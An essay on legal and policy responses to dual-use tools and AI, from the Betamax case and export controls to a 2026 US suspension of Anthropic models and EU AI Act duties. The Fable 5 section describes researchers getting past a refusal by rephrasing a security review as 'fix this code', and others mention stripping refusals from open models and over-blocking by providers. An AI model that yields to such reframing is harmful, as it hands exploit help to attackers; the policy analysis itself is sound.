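In 1976 two film studios sued Sony, arguing that it was liable when customers used its Betamax home video recorder to copy films and programmes from television. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It held that a company may sell copying equipment without being liable for customers' infringements if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme to watch later was one such use.

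The Sony test protects almost any general-purpose tool because a tool passes if its lawful uses are substantial, however much harm it can do. Anderljung and Hazell's formula, by contrast, weighs those uses against the harm. Ignoring the amount of harm is reasonable when the harm is a copied film, but a model that designs medicines would also pass, even if it could design nerve agents.

The test comes from copyright law, so it doesn't settle whether an AI company is liable for a cyberattack. The Court also noted that Sony's only contact with its customers was at the moment of sale. A developer who publishes a model's weights is in roughly the same position. The provider of a hosted model has a weaker claim to the same protection, because it stays in contact with its customers. The Court narrowed the protection in 2005, when it held that the file-sharing company Grokster could be liable because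 it had promoted its software for copying music and films illegally.

Export controls can restrict a tool whatever its seller intends. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 member countries, coordinates controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software", mainly to stop companies selling spyware to repressive governments. These covered programs for creating, delivering and operating such software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it.

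Defenders exchange the same knowledge. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product may send the company a working exploit to prove it, and the 2013 wording of the export controls might have required her to get a government licence first. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, later joined the American experts who renegotiated the controls. She recalls in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the wording was broad enough to threaten catastrophic delays for defenders.

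The US government proposed its own version of the export controls in 2015, but agreed to renegotiate after security companies and researchers objected. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technical exchanges for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The exemptions made the controls much better targeted, though an exporter can still lie about the purpose of an exchange. The members took four years to correct a few lines of text, which is a long time when attackers change their methods every few months. The American rules took effect only in 2022.

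### Makers who intend a crime

Under section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, in force since 2008, liability for hacking tools depends on what a person intends or believes. It is an offence to make or supply a program intending someone to use it for hacking or a similar computer crime, to supply one believing that someone is likely to use it that way, or to obtain one for such a crime. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

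Adam Mudd was 16 when he wrote Titanium Stresser, a program that overloads websites, and began renting it out. His customers used it for more than 1.7 million attacks. He pleaded guilty to charges that included supplying the program, and in 2017 a court sentenced him to two years' detention. Companies use similar programs to test how much traffic their own sites can handle, and selling one only for that purpose would not have been a crime.

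The rule on belief is harder to apply. The developer of a popular network scanner knows that some criminals use it, as does an AI company with a million users, even if only one in 10,000 is malicious. Somebody will almost certainly misuse the tool, although any particular user is very unlikely to, and the section doesn't specify which of these likelihoods matters. Guidance tells prosecutors to consider whether the maker designed the program mainly for crime, whether it is on sale through legitimate channels and how many people use it lawfully. This protects most honest toolmakers, but they have to rely on a prosecutor's judgement as well as the law.

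### People who publish the images

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, including realistic fakes, of an identifiable person without their consent. Threatening to publish them is also a crime. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, among other conditions. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

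Suppose a man uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of an adult colleague. He breaks the Act if he posts the picture online to humiliate her, but not by owning the generator or making the picture. The criminal part of the Act is very well targeted because it doesn't affect the painters and film studios that use the same generator. But an arrest may come too late to stop the picture spreading.

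The Act therefore also binds platforms. Since May 2026, they have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise a platform that fails to comply, but a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith can't be held liable for it, so a cautious company will remove doubtful images without much investigation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned before the Act passed that people could use false requests to suppress lawful content.

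### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

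Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a compulsory licence. It also tells the Attorney General to prioritise using existing laws to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. Another part directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

Ten days later, the government turned to compulsion. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that barred it from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, it cut off every user of both models, three days after Fable 5 became public.

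Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). His concern followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials concluded that if researchers in America could do this, so could the country's adversaries. That inference is fair because state hackers are at least as skilled, but the danger depends on what the technique lets them do.

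Anthropic answered that the Fable 5 jailbreak provided nothing that weaker models couldn't. One of the models that matched Fable 5's results was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that no American order could withdraw. Anthropic also warned that no company can entirely prevent such narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them would halt nearly all new releases.

Moussouris, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read the research, gave the most detailed independent account. The researchers took code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked Fable 5 to review it for security issues, but it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", and in several manual steps turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Luta Security argued that this was ordinary defensive work, and that no one could block it without making the model worse at repairing software. Testing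 a repair often involves trying to trigger the original flaw, which may explain why Anthropic described one result as a demonstration of an exploit.

More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. They called models of this class "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". These critics were not entirely impartial, because many wanted to use the models and Moussouris had received the research from Anthropic. But anyone with access to the rival models could test their central claim, and the government published no evidence against it.

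Some people suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a security blacklist. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. Senator Mark Warner accepted that export limits on advanced models might sometimes be justified, but questioned whether this one was based on objective security concerns. Nobody has shown that it wasn't, but a public explanation would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss.

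The legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department fairly often sends companies private letters that require a licence, typically for sales of chips to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found the breadth of this one unprecedented. Using a hosted model doesn't send the model abroad, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to three official opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that power already. An American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

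The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex to his letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier that blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and computing power for the government's tests.

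A short halt can be a sensible precaution while nobody knows how far a jailbreak reaches, but nationality was a poor basis for this one. An American criminal could have used the same technique, and a foreign intelligence agency could have logged in through a stolen American account. Hospitals and banks, both foreign and American, lost a defensive tool, while attackers lost almost nothing if weaker models really could do the same work.

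### How voluntary the US framework is

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model to only a small group of partners on 26 June. It got approval for a broad release on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that after the action against Anthropic, no developer could treat such a request as optional. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation published the same argument in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

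The argument is persuasive for that summer, when OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market. Two cases don't prove that every later release needed permission. But if developers do need permission in practice, they lack the protections a licensing law could provide, such as published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal.

Officials completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, whereas the proposed rule on cloud customers had gone out for public comment. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the framework, that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the government must keep models in high-security environments, limit which of its employees can use them and log their access.

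The framework excludes open models. That spares small developers and researchers a review, but it is an odd choice for security, since open-weight models are the ones nobody can recall if a danger appears later.

In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments. The executive order remains in force, but outsiders can't check how officials apply it. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined around the start of November to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

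### What the EU asks of providers

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on AI providers. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act in November 2025 but did not change these dates.

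While the Act was still being negotiated, Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, opposed any exemption for open models. One of his students at Berkeley had taken 15 minutes to install a version of Meta's Llama 2 without safety features on a laptop, and got compelling, if not fully coherent, answers about making a bomb. Harris wanted the same rules for open and closed models, though he accepted that developers of closed models would find them much easier to follow. Lawmakers settled on a partial exemption.

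| Duty under the AI Act | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation and inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce serious risks | No | No | Yes |
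| Report serious incidents and protect the model against theft | No | No | Yes |

To count as open, a model must have public weights and a licence that lets people freely use, change and share it. Moonshot's restrictive licence for Kimi K3 might not qualify. Developers can also lose the exemption for open models by charging for them.

A model loses the exemption from documentation if it poses "systemic risk", meaning it is advanced enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, though the developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, well above the threshold.

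A threshold based on computing is better than one based on whether a model is open or closed, because most open models can't do much damage. But computing is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, as it is with cloud customers. The Commission can also require a provider to withdraw a model, but for an open model that power is useful mainly before release.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models do little about people who remove a model's safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, so being based in China doesn't exempt Z.ai and Moonshot. But the Commission may still struggle to collect a fine from a company with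 no European business.

### Who pays for a mistake

Harris wanted developers to be liable for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". That would give them a strong reason to improve their safeguards, but it could also make them block too much. Suppose answering a request for help with an exploit earns the provider one cent and is worth $50 to an honest user, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the user is a criminal who will do $10,000 of damage. The expected damage is $10, so society gains if the provider answers. A provider that has to pay for all the damage would still refuse, because it would lose about $10 on average by answering.

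Without liability, the provider has the opposite incentive. It still earns its cent if the criminal would do $1 million of damage, which makes the expected damage $1,000, far more than the answer is worth. Concern for its reputation may restrain it, but a little-known company has little reputation to protect.

A law can reduce over-blocking by making providers liable only when they neglect reasonable precautions. Under such a law, a company that has tested its classifiers and investigated suspicious accounts gains little by refusing more requests. But if the law leaves "reasonable" vague, lawyers will advise caution, and the users who lose access usually can't sue. Developers of open-weight models can best protect themselves from broad liability by not publishing their models.

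Punishing only offenders avoids these problems because a law against extortion doesn't restrict honest users. It works best against people like Mudd, who lived in the country where he was prosecuted. It does little against the Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude for break-ins, because China's government is unlikely to hand anyone over. A criminal who hides his identity well may also ignore the threat of a long sentence because he doesn't expect to serve it. Courts also can't make someone who starts a pandemic compensate for the harm.

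Lawmakers who want providers to stop offenders that courts can't reach could also discourage wrongful blocking. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they suspend an account and to handle complaints about the decision. A similar duty for AI providers, with a deadline for answering appeals, would give a wrongly blocked security tester a remedy that the rules on dangerous models don't provide.
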